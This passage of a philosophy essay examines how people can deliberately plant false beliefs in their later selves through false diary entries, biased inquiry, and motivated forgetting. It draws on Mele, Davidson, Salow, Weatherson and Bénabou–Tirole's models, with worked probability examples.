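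Nick remembers his decision and his reasons for it. According to Cook, he can keep his belief because he has also changed his standards of evidence. The younger Nick thought that scripture settled such questions and foresaw that social pressure would change his mind. The older Nick thinks that the evidence settles them and that social pressure shaped his earlier view, so each can explain away the other's opinion. Cook adds that the example doesn't depend on evolution being true, and that a biologist with a strong enough motive could have come to reject evolution in the same way.

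The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an atheist who sets out to make himself believe in God because it seems the best bet. He succeeds, remembers exactly what he did, and concludes that God's grace led him to the truth by a misguided path.

These cases show that Elster's principle is too strong as a claim about what people can believe. But Nick, unlike Mary, can review the fossils, experiments and arguments he met at Harvard and ask whether they support his conclusion. His plan explains how he came to study them, but it does not make them bad. If the plan has corrupted his standards, he may be mistaken, as Briggs's graduate of William James University may be, but he still has reasons to offer. Mary has only an entry in a book, and once she remembers that she would have written 17 September whatever the true date was, she has no reason to believe it.

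So the second step depends on what is being planted. A person who plants a bare conclusion has to forget where it came from, but one who plants a whole way of judging evidence can remember, provided that his later self no longer sees the origin as a reason for doubt. Planting a way of judging evidence is much harder, and took Nick six years.

### Why it looks impossible at one time

If Mary tried to do all this in an afternoon, she would run into two difficulties that philosophers have discussed at length. Both come from assuming that a person deceives herself the way she deceives others. In an ordinary deception, the deceiver knows the truth and intentionally gets the victim to believe something false.

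The *static paradox* concerns the self-deceiver's state of mind. As deceiver she believes that the meeting is on the 10th, but as victim she believes that it is not, and it is hard to see how she could consciously believe both. The *dynamic paradox* concerns her project. She has to know what she is doing to carry out the deception, but she has to be unaware of it to be taken in.

Neither difficulty arises when three months separate the deceiver from the victim.

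| | Mary when she writes the entry | Mary when she reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief about the meeting | It is on 10 September | It is on 17 September |
| Her intention | To make her later self believe it is on the 17th | To find out when the meeting is |
| Her knowledge of the plan | Complete | None |

At no time does she hold contradictory beliefs, and at no time is she both carrying out the trick and falling for it.

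Mele agrees that people can intentionally deceive themselves in this way. His example is Ike, a forgetful prankster who has often forged entries in his friends' diaries. Ike writes in his own diary that he was particularly brilliant in class that day, reads the entry some weeks later, and believes it. Because Ike knew the entry was false and wrote it in order to be deceived, Mele sees no reason to deny that Ike deceived himself intentionally.

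Many philosophers think such cases are irrelevant because they have little in common with what people usually mean by self-deception. A man who refuses to see that his wife is having an affair, for example, has not written himself a false note and waited to forget it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objections that much self-deception seems to happen at once, and that many of the drawn-out cases lack the inner tension of the familiar ones. Mele notes that some readers, following Donald Davidson and McLaughlin, may deny that Ike's case is self-deception. Robert Audi, commenting on Mele's article, also wants to distinguish self-deception from deception that a person merely causes in himself.

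They may be right about the word, but it makes no difference to the person who later relies on the diary. If Ike applies for a scholarship because he believes his diary's account of his brilliance in class, he is just as mistaken whatever philosophers call it.

### Davidson's divided mind

Davidson tried to explain how a person could intentionally deceive himself without a long interval. In his example, which Correia retells, Carlos has good reason to think that he will fail his driving test. The thought is painful, and a little confidence might help him, so he has a practical motive for believing that he will pass. On Davidson's account, Carlos may act on that motive by turning his attention away from the evidence that he will fail or by looking for evidence that he will pass. He does this partly because he is aware that the evidence points to failure.

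Davidson therefore needs Carlos to keep his unwelcome belief, because it explains his behaviour, and to acquire the welcome one as well. To allow this, Davidson supposes that a boundary in the mind can keep the two apart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* explains that he distinguishes believing two propositions that contradict each other from believing a contradiction. Carlos may believe that he will pass and also believe that he will fail, so long as he never combines them into the belief that he will both pass and fail. Davidson compared the self-deceiver's mind to a brain with "a perhaps self-inflicted lobotomy", but he did not think that the boundary creates two agents inside one person.

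Davidson's boundary keeps the deceiver's knowledge away from the person deceived in Carlos's case, as the three months do in Mary's. But everyone has independent evidence that memories fade, while the evidence for the boundary is mostly that self-deception would be hard to explain without it. Correia notes that Davidson admitted this. Correia also quotes Roy Baumeister's observation that a person has to notice something before he can take care not to notice it, by which time it is too late.

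Psychologists have looked for people who hold contradictory beliefs in this way. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played recordings of voices to people. Some people wrongly said that a voice was not their own, yet had the bodily reactions that usually go with recognising one's own voice, such as changes in the skin's electrical response. Gur and Sackeim inferred that these people both believed and disbelieved that the voice was theirs. Mele doubts that a skin response is a belief. He also reports that another team got similar results with the voices of acquaintances, so the reaction may show only that a voice is familiar.

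### Bias without a plan

Mele thinks that most self-deception needs neither a boundary nor an intention. A person wants something to be true, and the want affects how he handles the evidence, without his deciding to deceive himself. In one example, a journal has rejected Don's article. He reads the referees' comments hoping that they were wrong, and decides that they misunderstood a crucial point. A few weeks later he rereads everything more calmly and sees that they were right. In another example, Sid is fond of a classmate, Roz, who refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend. Sid concludes that she is playing hard to get.

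Mele gives four conditions that are together enough for someone to deceive himself into a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. He treats the relevant evidence in a way that his motives have biased.
3. This biased treatment causes him to acquire the belief, and does so in a normal way.
4. The evidence he has supports the opposite conclusion better.

None of these requires him to have known the truth at any stage. Mele later added that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance that he is wrong, and that he arrives at his belief by critical reasoning which he wrongly thinks is properly directed. The second addition fits the prejudiced detective well, since he did reason about the clues and thought he had done so properly.

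A 1987 experiment by Ziva Kunda, which Mele describes, shows how motives can work this way. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease associated with cancer in its advanced stages, then rate how convinced they were on a six-point scale. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little. The article did not threaten the men, and among them heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced than light ones.

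When the article described a fairly modest danger, the women who drank a lot of coffee were as convinced as the other women. Better evidence from years of drinking coffee without harm would not explain this. Mele suggests that the threatened women looked harder for faults in the article or read it less carefully, either of which they could have done without a plan.

William Talbott and José Luis Bermúdez object that this makes self-deception too automatic. People want many things to be true but deceive themselves about only a few of them. Don may have wanted his article to be ready as much as he later wanted the referees to be wrong, yet he kept revising it for another week. Talbott thinks the best explanation is that Don intended to deceive himself about the referees but not about whether the article was ready.

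Mele replies that something must then explain why Don formed the intention only once, and that the same thing might have biased him directly. Perhaps he was very anxious not to submit a paper before it was ready, and much less anxious about misjudging some referees. Mele's answer centers on how much harm a mistake would do. Parents whose son is accused of treason will suffer terribly if they wrongly reject his innocence, and lose little if they wrongly accept it. For the intelligence agents who work under the son, wrongly accepting his innocence could be dangerous. So the parents will need less evidence than the agents to conclude that he is innocent, even if everyone hopes he is. Bermúdez objects that people often have such incentives and still do not deceive themselves.

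I think Mele has the stronger argument for everyday cases, but his account does not cover Mary's case.

 She treated her evidence about the date perfectly well and then wrote down something else.

Bias and planting therefore threaten different assumptions. Don, Sid and the prejudiced detective believed their conclusions, and their later selves can go wrong by assuming they were competent. Mary and Ike did not believe what they wrote, and their later selves go wrong by assuming non-interference. Asking Don to argue the referees' side might have helped him, but asking Mary to double-check the date would only have made her more certain of which day to avoid.

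Some cases fall in between. In another of Mele's examples, Beth is twelve and her father has died. She likes to look at photographs of the two of them playing, and she avoids thinking about the many times he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. Eventually she believes, wrongly, that he cared more for her than for anyone else. Her choices about what to look at were interference, but she did not plant an illusion, because she never aimed at the belief. Gibson argues in *Self-deception as omission* that in many or most cases of self-deception, the process that forms the belief is separate from the intentional act for which the person is responsible. The prejudiced detective would fit this pattern if he had noticed his dislike of Plum, done nothing about it, and let it shape his judgment.

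Correia raises a further problem for the view that self-deception is intentional. People also deceive themselves into believing things they would hate to be true. A jealous man, for example, becomes convinced that his faithful partner is betraying him, and it is hard to see why he would choose to believe that. Over a longer period, however, a past self can have a good reason to plant an unwelcome belief. The woman who wrote "They are crooks" expected the note to keep her away from the firm, though she did not expect to enjoy reading it.

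### Doubts about the accusation

Van Fraassen thinks that when someone accuses her past self of being biased or of lying to her, the accusation is much less secure than it seems. He tells a story about a man who has agreed to meet a former lover, Mme. X, after many years. A week before the meeting, the man falls violently in love with a woman he has met on the Metro. The reader is tempted to conclude that the man was deceiving himself, and that he fell in love to avoid a reconciliation he had never really wanted.

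Van Fraassen then points out that another explanation fits the facts equally well. The man may have wanted the reconciliation very much and been frightened of a second rejection. It would be convenient for him to believe afterwards that he had never wanted it, because he would then have lost nothing. So his verdict that he deceived himself might itself be self-deception, and if he later concluded that it was, that conclusion would be open to the same charge. Van Fraassen argues that once people take this possibility seriously, it undermines all their stories about themselves, including the ones in which they accuse themselves of self-deception.

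He argues that looking inward will not settle the matter, because people deceive themselves by the same means they use to change their minds rationally. In both cases they give more weight to some evidence, think of new possibilities, or come to value different things. He concludes that a charge of self-deception makes sense only from a point of view that the accused does not share. Nobody can sensibly say "I am now deceiving myself about this, in this particular way", although a person can say that she used to, or that she must be deceiving herself about something.

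This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to know whether she was biased ten years ago. It is less serious for Mary, because a plant usually involves some definite act. She can find out from the organiser's records whether she wrote the wrong date. She may never know whether any error was deliberate, but she can correct the date anyway.

The warning about convenient accusations also applies to claims that a belief was planted. Van Fraassen mentions a poem by George Crabbe in which an old sailor, back home with his first love, dreams of the wife and children he left behind in Spain. Such a man could console himself by deciding that his happiness there had been an illusion, since he would then have nothing to regret. Similarly, if the woman with the note about the firm were short of money and the firm offered her a job, she would have a motive to decide that the note was a trick.

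### Experiments on accepting and forgetting

Mary's plan works only if her later self accepts a false record and forgets an inconvenient truth. Psychologists and economists have studied both effects, though seldom in people who were trying to fool themselves.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked them which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice, but on some trials used sleight of hand to give them the other one. People missed most of these swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. A later study found a similar effect with political opinions, which people are likely to care about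 more than a stranger's looks. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues altered people's answers to political questions and asked them to explain the altered answers. Many accepted these as their own, and their attitudes later shifted in the same direction.

Cochran and colleagues (2016), in *Memory Blindness*, studied a case closer to Mary's diary. They showed people slides of a crime, asked what they remembered, and later gave them back their own reports with some details changed. Most people didn't notice the changes, and when they were tested again, their memories had shifted towards the altered reports. So if Mary still faintly remembers the 10th, reading "17 September" in her own diary may replace that memory rather than just fill a gap.

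In all these experiments, the experimenter altered the record. The participants had not planned to forget anything and had no reason to suspect themselves. The results support the third step of Mary's plan, that people readily accept a false record as their own, but they do not show whether people who knew they were inclined to play such tricks on themselves would accept it as readily.

Research suggests that people's motives affect what they forget. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Florian Zimmermann (2020) gave people feedback on how they had done in an intelligence test compared with others. Good and bad news both affected their opinions of themselves at first. A month later the good news still did, but the effect of the bad news had largely faded, and people were worse at recalling it. The pattern was weaker when people had incentives to be accurate, which suggests that they could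 still recall some of the bad news. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, David Huffman, Collin Raymond and Julia Shvets (2022) found something similar outside the laboratory, among managers who competed repeatedly for bonuses and learned their rank each time. The managers tended to remember their past results as better than they were, and those with rosier memories also tended to be more overconfident about the next round.

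Both findings fit a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which people can make bad news harder for their later selves to recall, but neither finding shows that anyone did so deliberately. A manager may forget a poor quarter simply because he prefers to think about the good ones, as Beth did with her photographs. It is also unclear whether Mary could count on this kind of forgetting, since she has to forget a date and a small act of dishonesty rather than a blow to her pride.

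An older experiment, by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky (1984), is unusual because the participants tampered with the evidence themselves. As Mele describes it, they twice held a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer bear it. Between trials, the experimenters told some of them that a greater tolerance on the second trial indicated a healthy heart, and told others that a lower tolerance did. The participants' tolerance tended to shift in the direction they had been told was healthy, and most denied having tried to change it.

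Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many participants believed they had not tried to influence their results, but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele thinks the second belief is unnecessary to explain their behaviour. Wanting a good diagnosis could have led them to keep their arms in the water longer, or take them out sooner, without realising why. If Quattrone and Tversky are right, people can falsify evidence about themselves and hide this from themselves within a single session. On Mele's account, the participants had nothing to forget because they never knew they were falsifying evidence.

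## When a later self can detect or discount a planted belief

Mary's false diary entry fools her only if her later self believes it without question. If her later self knows she is inclined to such tricks, she can resist them by putting less trust in every convenient entry, even when she can't tell which ones are false. How well this protects her depends on what she still knows about her past self. It also makes her put less trust in convenient entries that are true.

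### Why nobody can plan to be persuaded

A person who forgets nothing has much better protection. Suppose the detective has not yet solved the murder and would like to end up believing it was Plum, since the only other suspect is his brother-in-law Green. He does not intend to lie to himself or erase anything. He only means to choose which witnesses to question. Let H be the claim that Plum did it, and E a statement that some witness may or may not make. The detective will conditionalize on whichever happens. The average of his two possible later credences, weighted by how likely he thinks each is, comes to

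P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

Multiplying his credence in H given E by his credence in E gives his credence that both are true, so the sum equals

P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H).

His expected later credence therefore equals his current credence. The same reasoning works for any number of possible outcomes. Reflection also requires this equality, but here it follows just from how he will update.

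Suppose he is 50 per cent confident that Plum did it, and decides to question a valet whom Plum dismissed. He thinks the valet is 90 per cent likely to accuse Plum if Plum is guilty, and 60 per cent likely to do so out of spite if Plum is innocent.

| | The valet accuses Plum | The valet does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this outcome | 75% | 25% |
| Credence in Plum's guilt afterwards | 60% | 20% |

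The valet will probably accuse Plum, as the detective hopes, but an accusation would raise the detective's credence in Plum's guilt by only 10 points, while a refusal would lower it by 30. His expected credence is therefore still 50 per cent. A more spiteful valet would not help. If the chance of an accusation were 99 per cent when Plum is guilty and 90 per cent when Plum is innocent, the detective could be almost sure of hearing one, but it would raise his credence only to about 52 per cent.

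The detective also cannot expect the interview to raise his confidence in Plum's guilt whatever the truth is. On average, his credence will rise to 56 per cent if Plum is guilty and fall to 44 per cent if Plum is innocent. But even if Plum is innocent, the valet will probably accuse him and mislead the detective a little.

The limit still gives the detective some freedom if he only wants to reach a certain level of confidence. He might question witnesses until his credence in Plum's guilt reaches 90 per cent, and then stop. But his chance of reaching 90 per cent is at most 5 in 9, because any higher chance would push his expected credence above 50 per cent.

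### Choosing one's evidence

Derek Parfit thought people could do better than this. He suggested that someone who wants to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists, while still responding rationally to everything he reads. Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that this does not work. Salow's example is a man who wants to believe his colleagues like him, whether or not they do, and considers asking only the people most likely to say so.

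Salow treats an inquiry as a way of collecting evidence, and calls it biased towards a claim if the person inquiring should expect it to increase their evidence for that claim. This excludes cruder methods, such as printing the case for a claim in a clean, bold font on good paper and the case against it in Comic Sans. Someone who did this might well find the first more persuasive, but they would be exploiting their own bad judgment, since the presentation doesn't change the evidence.

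The difficulty with Parfit's method is that the reader knows how he chose the book. If he picks up a creationist book, he already expects it to contain some facts that are awkward for evolutionary theory, and he should have allowed for them before opening it. If the facts turn out to be less awkward than he expected, the book should make him more confident of evolution. Salow compares him to a juror who has just heard the prosecution. The juror knew the prosecutor would present only incriminating facts, so he should ask whether they were more incriminating than he would have expected if the defendant were innocent.

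An inquiry may be unbiased even if it cannot end until the favoured side is ahead. In another of Salow's examples, a man knows that a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and he decides to toss it until heads are in the lead. He is sure to reach that point, but the tosses may not be evidence that the coin is biased. Suppose the biased coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A head on the first toss favours the biased coin by only 1.2 to 1, while 50 heads against 49 tails favour the fair coin by about 6 to 1.

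Salow adds that people often give too little weight to how their evidence was selected. Parfit's reader may therefore succeed in practice, but only because he reasons badly about what he reads. Similarly, if the detective forgets to allow for the valet's grudge, he can easily leave the interview much too confident that it was Plum.

### When the limit fails

The derivation assumed that the later self would update on everything the earlier self knew and whatever she had learned since. Forgetting can break that assumption. Salow describes a woman who asks a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular, knowing that by then she will have forgotten asking.

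Suppose she is 40 per cent confident that she is popular. A year later, having forgotten her request, she hears from her friend that she is. She assumes that he would be 90 per cent likely to say so if it were true and 20 per cent likely if it were not, so her credence rises to 75 per cent. When she made the request, she could predict this rise whether or not she was popular. If she had remembered the request, her credence would have stayed at 40 per cent, because he would have said so either way. Salow sets this case aside because the method, which Mary also used, works only by depriving her of important information.

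However, forgetting one request is not enough if she remembers that she tends to make them, because she can then discount the compliment without detecting the trick. Suppose she knows that she arranges about half of the compliments her friend might pay her, and that he always pays those. An unarranged compliment is still 90 per cent likely if she is popular and 20 per cent likely if she is not. The overall chance of a compliment is then 95 per cent if she is popular and 60 per cent if she is not, so his remark raises her credence that she is popular to only about 51 per cent.

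The other exception concerns people who cannot tell what evidence they have. Many philosophers think that someone who sees a red wall in ordinary light has conclusive evidence that it is red. If she sees a white wall under a red lamp, her evidence is only that it looks red, but she cannot tell that she lacks conclusive evidence. These philosophers reject what Salow calls the *access principle*, that a person's evidence always settles what is and is not part of it.

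Salow thinks their view would let people fish for compliments with no risk of disappointment. The woman could ask a friend who knows whether she is popular to paint a white wall red if she is, and otherwise to shine a red lamp on it. Suppose she starts out 50 per cent confident that she is popular. If she is, she will see a red wall and become certain that she is popular. If she is not, she will get no evidence and stay at 50 per cent. Her expected credence is then 75 per cent, although she will forget nothing. Michael Titelbaum had made the same observation in *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010), and Salow takes the term *no-lose investigation* from him, for an inquiry that might produce evidence for a claim but cannot produce evidence against it.

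Because the procedure is obviously useless, Salow concludes that the account of evidence behind it must be wrong. On his view, when she looks at the wall, she learns only that it looks red, which she expected anyway. Salow admits that this makes it hard to explain how anyone knows that ordinary red walls are red. He also mentions a compromise, that the access principle may sometimes fail but a rational person must always be sure it holds for her. In *Elusive Externalism*, Salow (2017) develops a similar idea, on which the counterexamples are real but no rational person can suspect that her own case is one of them.

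A possible reply is that genuine things often have a quality that fakes lack. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio points out that a person may mistake a fake for the real thing, yet know at once that the real thing is no fake. Salow considers someone waiting in a coffee shop for an old school friend. Several strangers look vaguely familiar, but when the friend walks in he recognises her immediately. If he knew beforehand that he was certain to recognise her, he could rule out anyone who looked only vaguely familiar. If he might fail to recognise her, a vaguely familiar face could be hers or a stranger's.

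A person might sometimes be able to detect a planted memory. Suppose the hypnotised detective knows that whenever he has really solved a case, he can remember at least the room he was sitting in. If he is convinced of Plum's guilt but remembers no room, he has good evidence that he never solved this case. The test won't work if the hypnotist knew about it and also planted a memory of a room.

### Memories that the monks might have replaced

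In Arntzenius's story of Shangri-La, a traveller goes by the mountains after monks toss a fair coin to choose between that route and the sea. Before the toss, they tell him that anyone they send by sea arrives with false memories of the mountains.

| | Before the toss | On the mountain path | In Shangri-La |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that he travels by the mountains | 50% | 100% | 50% |

On the path he can see where he is. Nobody interferes with his memory afterwards, and he learns nothing unexpected, yet Arntzenius thinks his credence should fall back to one half when he arrives.

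The traveller breaks the rule of conditionalization, which never lowers a credence of 1. Someone on the path who wanted to remain certain could not do so by thinking harder or remembering better. But the monks' trick does not raise anyone's average confidence that he came by the mountains. Before the toss, a traveller is 50 per cent confident that he will go that way, and he can predict that he will be 50 per cent confident afterwards that he did. A traveller who goes by sea gains some false confidence that he came by the mountains, while one who goes by the mountains loses some justified confidence that he did.

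How much trust the mountain traveller loses depends on how often the monks carry out the replacement. If they do it after a proportion m of sea journeys, and leave the other sea travellers with true memories, then someone who remembers the mountains should have a credence of

1 / (1 + m)

that he was there. That is 50 per cent when m is 1, about 67 per cent when m is 0.5, about 91 per cent when it is 0.1, and about 99 per cent when it is 0.01. The mere possibility of a planted memory is enough to remove his certainty, but it takes a substantial probability to destroy his trust.

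People can put themselves in the same position without the monks. Suppose the detective tosses a coin to decide whether to examine the clues or pay a hypnotist to convince him that he has examined them and that they point to Plum. The coin sends him to the clues, which prove that Plum did it. Years later he remembers the arrangement and remembers solving the case, but not how the coin landed. If Plum and Green were equally likely suspects and he never misreads clues, his credence in Plum's guilt should now be about 67 per cent. His willingness to deceive himself should lower his confidence in a conclusion he drew from real clues, even though he never went to the hypnotist.

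### Weatherson's reply

In *Memory, Belief and Time*, Weatherson (2015) holds a version of the preservation account, on which someone who learned a fact and remembers it still has the fact itself as evidence and need not infer it from an apparent memory. He rejects the view, suggested by cases like Shangri-La, that a person's evidence about the past consists only of how things now seem to him.

Weatherson imagines that the traveller, Hugh, is wearing a camera hidden in his glasses. Laurie watches the journey on a distant screen and sees the mountains. That night Laurie can be sure which way Hugh went, but Hugh apparently cannot, although both saw the same path and nobody has tampered with either memory. Someone who thinks evidence consists of present appearances can explain this easily, because only Hugh's apparent memories might be the monks' work. Weatherson agrees that Hugh should not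 trust his memory, but only because Hugh has a positive reason to doubt it, which defeats evidence he would otherwise have kept.

To support this, he describes a second traveller, Sati. At the foot of the paths, an attendant makes her choose between two yeast extracts, Vegemite and Marmite. She has always preferred Vegemite, so she chooses it, and the priests send her by the mountains. When she arrives, she learns that the priests toss a coin for anyone who chooses Marmite. If the coin sends a Marmite eater by sea, they give him false memories of a mountain journey and of a lifelong preference for Vegemite. One such man, Joe, now seems to remember exactly what Sati remembers.

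Weatherson thinks that Sati still knows she came by the mountains and that Joe should not be confident that he did. Hugh would have had false memories if one coin toss had gone the other way. Sati would have had them only if she had been a different sort of person for most of her life and had then also lost the toss. She has learned only that she would have had reason to distrust her memory if things had been different, which is not a reason to distrust it now.

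A critic could object that if half of all travellers choose Marmite and half of those go by sea, then 50 per cent of all travellers truly remember choosing Vegemite and 25 per cent falsely remember it. A third of the people with memories like Sati's would be wrong, so it seems that she should be about 67 per cent confident that her memory is true. Weatherson's account allows her to reject this conclusion, because how probable something is for her depends on her evidence. He thinks that her evidence includes the fact that she has always liked Vegemite, which the calculation leaves out.

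His answer prevents a general loss of trust because, although anyone can imagine a duplicate with false memories, most people have no reason to think they are one. However, Joe will defend his memories in exactly the same words as Sati, and neither can find out by reflection which of them is right. Someone who suspects that he has planted beliefs in himself is like Hugh if he remembers once paying a hypnotist, or if other people tell him that he did, and closer to Sati if he has only read that some people do such things.

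Weatherson insists that Shangri-La shows that doubts about memory can take away a person's evidence, but he leaves the explanation for later work. It is easy to see why people should not accept new evidence from an unreliable source. On his account, though, memory does not supply evidence but keeps what the person already had, so it is unclear why doubting it should take that evidence away. If he did not accept that such doubts can do this, his account would permit something like the trick with the red wall. A person who wanted to believe that he had crossed the mountains could submit to the monks' coin toss, knowing that he would be certain if he had crossed them and would notice nothing wrong if he had not.

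### Keeping beliefs when the evidence gets worse

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, defends a more general policy of keeping beliefs. He considers people whose evidence comes to reveal less than it used to. In one example, a man begins on Monday to build an exact duplicate of his brain, which he will keep alive in a vat. He is rightly confident that he is not a brain in a vat. On Friday he switches the duplicate on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as he has. On some common assumptions about evidence, none of his evidence now favours his being the man over his being the brain.

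Schwarz argues that he should still be confident that he is the man. He knew on Monday that he would switch the duplicate on, and that knowledge gave him no reason then to doubt what he was. Schwarz's principle is, roughly, that people should not change their minds because of information they knew they would receive. Schwarz also argues that someone who let his beliefs follow the worsening evidence would foreseeably make them less accurate and would be open to a Dutch book.

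His remaining argument is that such a person could manipulate his evidence to become more confident of things he wants to be true. Suppose a man knows he is fatally ill. He arranges for a hundred healthy duplicates of himself to be made, each with his memories and no way to tell that it is healthy. If he ought to divide his confidence equally among the 101 people he might now be, he should become 99 per cent confident that he is well. But he has done nothing about his illness except reduce his evidence of it. If this is absurd, it seems he should go on believing that he is ill.

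The same principle seems to support the mountain traveller's certainty. While on the path, he knows he is there and that the monks will leave his memory alone, and he can foresee everything he will learn when he arrives. But Schwarz allows that there may be exceptions for people with reason to doubt their own rationality, and a traveller with reason to doubt his memory might be another exception. Schwarz also calls most of his examples far-fetched, and says that proportioning beliefs to present evidence may give sensible results in ordinary situations.

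A standard measure of inaccuracy is the square of the distance between a person's credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. If every traveller in Shangri-La is 50 per cent confident that he came by the mountains, the average inaccuracy is 0.25. If only the mountain travellers kept their certainty and the sea travellers stayed at 50 per cent, it would fall to 0.125. But the sea travellers also seem to remember being certain on a mountain path. If every traveller keeps the certainty he seems to remember, half of them will be wrong and the average will rise to 0.5. Keeping one's old beliefs is the more accurate policy for people who can tell which beliefs are old, but a successfully planted belief takes that ability away.

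### Past and present selves as players

In these stories the later self either trusts a memory or doubts it, and the earlier self does not respond. In Bénabou and Tirole's *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, each self takes the other into account. The past self decides how hard to try to forget bad news, knowing that the present self may be suspicious. When the present self remembers no bad news, it decides how much to trust that memory, knowing that the past self may have tampered with it.

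The past self has a reason to tamper with the later self's beliefs because people give too much weight to immediate costs. Suppose a project has a 50 per cent chance of earning a man 100. In advance, he wants to attempt it if the effort will cost him less than 50. When the time comes, he gives the future reward only 70 per cent of the weight he gave it before, so he will work only if the effort costs less than 35. If it costs 40, he will give up, against his earlier wishes. If he believed his chance of success was about 71 per cent, he would work whenever the effort cost less than about 50, as his past self wanted.

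In the model, the past self receives either bad news about his ability or no news, which counts as good. No bad news arrives with probability q. If bad news does arrive, the present self remembers it with probability r, which the past self can influence by avoiding reminders, dwelling on praise or finding fault with the critic. Memories can disappear, but nobody can invent one. So if the present self remembers bad news, it is genuine. If he remembers none, either there was none, which has probability q, or there was some and he forgot it, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − r). The probability that there really was none is therefore

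q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − r)).

In the table, q is 0.7. The last column also assumes that the man's chance of success is 80 per cent if there was no bad news and 40 per cent if there was.

| Chance of remembering bad news (r) | Probability that there was none, if he recalls none | Estimated chance of success, if he recalls none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.5 | about 82% | 73% |
| 0 | 70% | 68% |

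The limit on expected credence applies here too. Before any news arrives, the man is 70 per cent confident that there will be no bad news. If r is 0.5, he has an 85 per cent chance of later recalling none and being 82 per cent confident that there was none, so his expected later confidence is still 70 per cent. But a past self who has already received bad news can expect his later self to be 41 per cent confident, on average, that there was none. A past self who received no bad news loses by this, because his later self will be only 82 per cent confident of something true.

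### Forgetting that sustains itself

The game is in equilibrium when neither self is mistaken about the other's policy. The past self forgets as much as is worth his while, given how far the present self will trust his memory, and the present self trusts his memory as much as the past self's actual rate of forgetting warrants.

Suppose that forgetting takes no effort, that the effort a task requires is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that the present self gives the reward 70 per cent of its proper weight, as before. After bad news, the real chance of success is 40 per cent, but the past self would most like the present self to believe it is 57 per cent. More confidence than that would lead him to attempt some things that are not worth the effort. On these figures, forgetting is worthwhile if it leaves the present self less than about 74 per cent confident of success, and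 harmful if it leaves him more confident.

If the present self assumes that he always remembers bad news, he will be 80 per cent confident when he recalls none. Forgetting would then make him too bold, so the past self prefers to remember, and the assumption is correct. If the present self assumes that he always forgets bad news, he will be only 68 per cent confident when he recalls none. Forgetting is then worthwhile, so the past self forgets, and this assumption is also correct. In a third equilibrium, he remembers bad news about 61 per cent of the time, and the past self is indifferent between remembering and forgetting.

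The same man, with the same abilities and willpower, could therefore be honest with himself or habitually in denial, and either habit would sustain itself. Both habits are possible only when his willpower is moderate. Bénabou and Tirole prove that, when forgetting is free, people with strong enough willpower always remember and those with weak enough willpower always forget. With the figures used here, he will always forget if he gives the reward less than about 67 per cent of its proper weight, and always remember if he gives it more than about 74 per cent.

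His suspicion protects him from being fooled on average, but he has to apply it to good news too. If he always forgets bad news and has had none, he will be 68 per cent confident of success when he should be 80 per cent. He will then give up whenever the effort costs between about 48 and 56, although he would have gone on if he had trusted himself. Bénabou and Tirole compare him to a ruler whose courtiers dare not bring him bad news, and to a child whose parents praise everything he does.

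In this example he does much better by being honest with himself. Averaged over good and bad news, he loses about thirteen times as much by doubting good news as he gains by forgetting bad news. Bénabou and Tirole show that honesty is always better when all levels of effort are equally likely, as they are here. Forgetting can help him if his willpower is weak and he seldom meets a task so demanding that he gives up even when he recalls no bad news. But people do not always end up with the better habit. A man may go on forgetting because he already distrusts his memory, and in some versions of the game forgetting is the only equilibrium, even though he would be better off if he could commit to remembering.

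Suspicion also does not prevent most people from thinking too well of themselves. Bénabou and Tirole (2001), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, imagine a population in which two thirds of people receive bad news about their ability and three quarters of those forget it. Everyone who recalls no bad news is 40 per cent confident that there was none. That is 40 points too high for the half of the population who forgot bad news and 60 points too low for the third who never received any, so the errors cancel out across the population. Five sixths of the population still believe that they are better than average.

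### A present self who suspects too little

All this assumes that the present self knows how much he tends to forget. Bénabou and Tirole also consider a present self who allows for only part of it. Let π be the share of his forgetting that he allows for, from 0 if he is completely naive to 1 if he is fully aware of it. On recalling no bad news, he thinks the probability that there was none is

q / (q + π(1 − q)(1 − r)).

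If he always forgets bad news and q is 0.7, this is 70 per cent when π is 1, about 82 per cent when π is 0.5, and 100 per cent when π is 0. Whatever happened, a completely naive man becomes certain that there was no bad news, so his past self can raise his average confidence. He also escapes self-doubt, since he takes good news at full value.

Naivety can also make a past self more honest. In the example above, a completely naive man who forgot his bad news would be 80 per cent confident of success. That is more confident than his past self wants him to be, so his past self would let him remember. If his willpower were weaker, his past self would still make him forget. Bénabou and Tirole think complete naivety is implausible, because someone who regularly suppresses bad news will probably notice the habit. They find that their results about self-sustaining habits and their harms still hold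 as long as he is sufficiently aware of what he does.

It is easier to notice a habit of self-deception than to detect a single instance. Bénabou and Tirole observe that a man may remember that he drank a lot of wine one evening but not how much he simply wanted the wine, so he cannot work out whether he was trying to forget something. Kopylov and Noor (2009) use a different model in *Self-Deception and Choice*, where a woman still remembers her earlier opinion. She tells herself that she had overlooked something at the time, but she cannot rule out that she is deceiving herself, so she may still give the earlier opinion some weight. Mary cannot do this because she has forgotten the real date and has no earlier opinion to return to.

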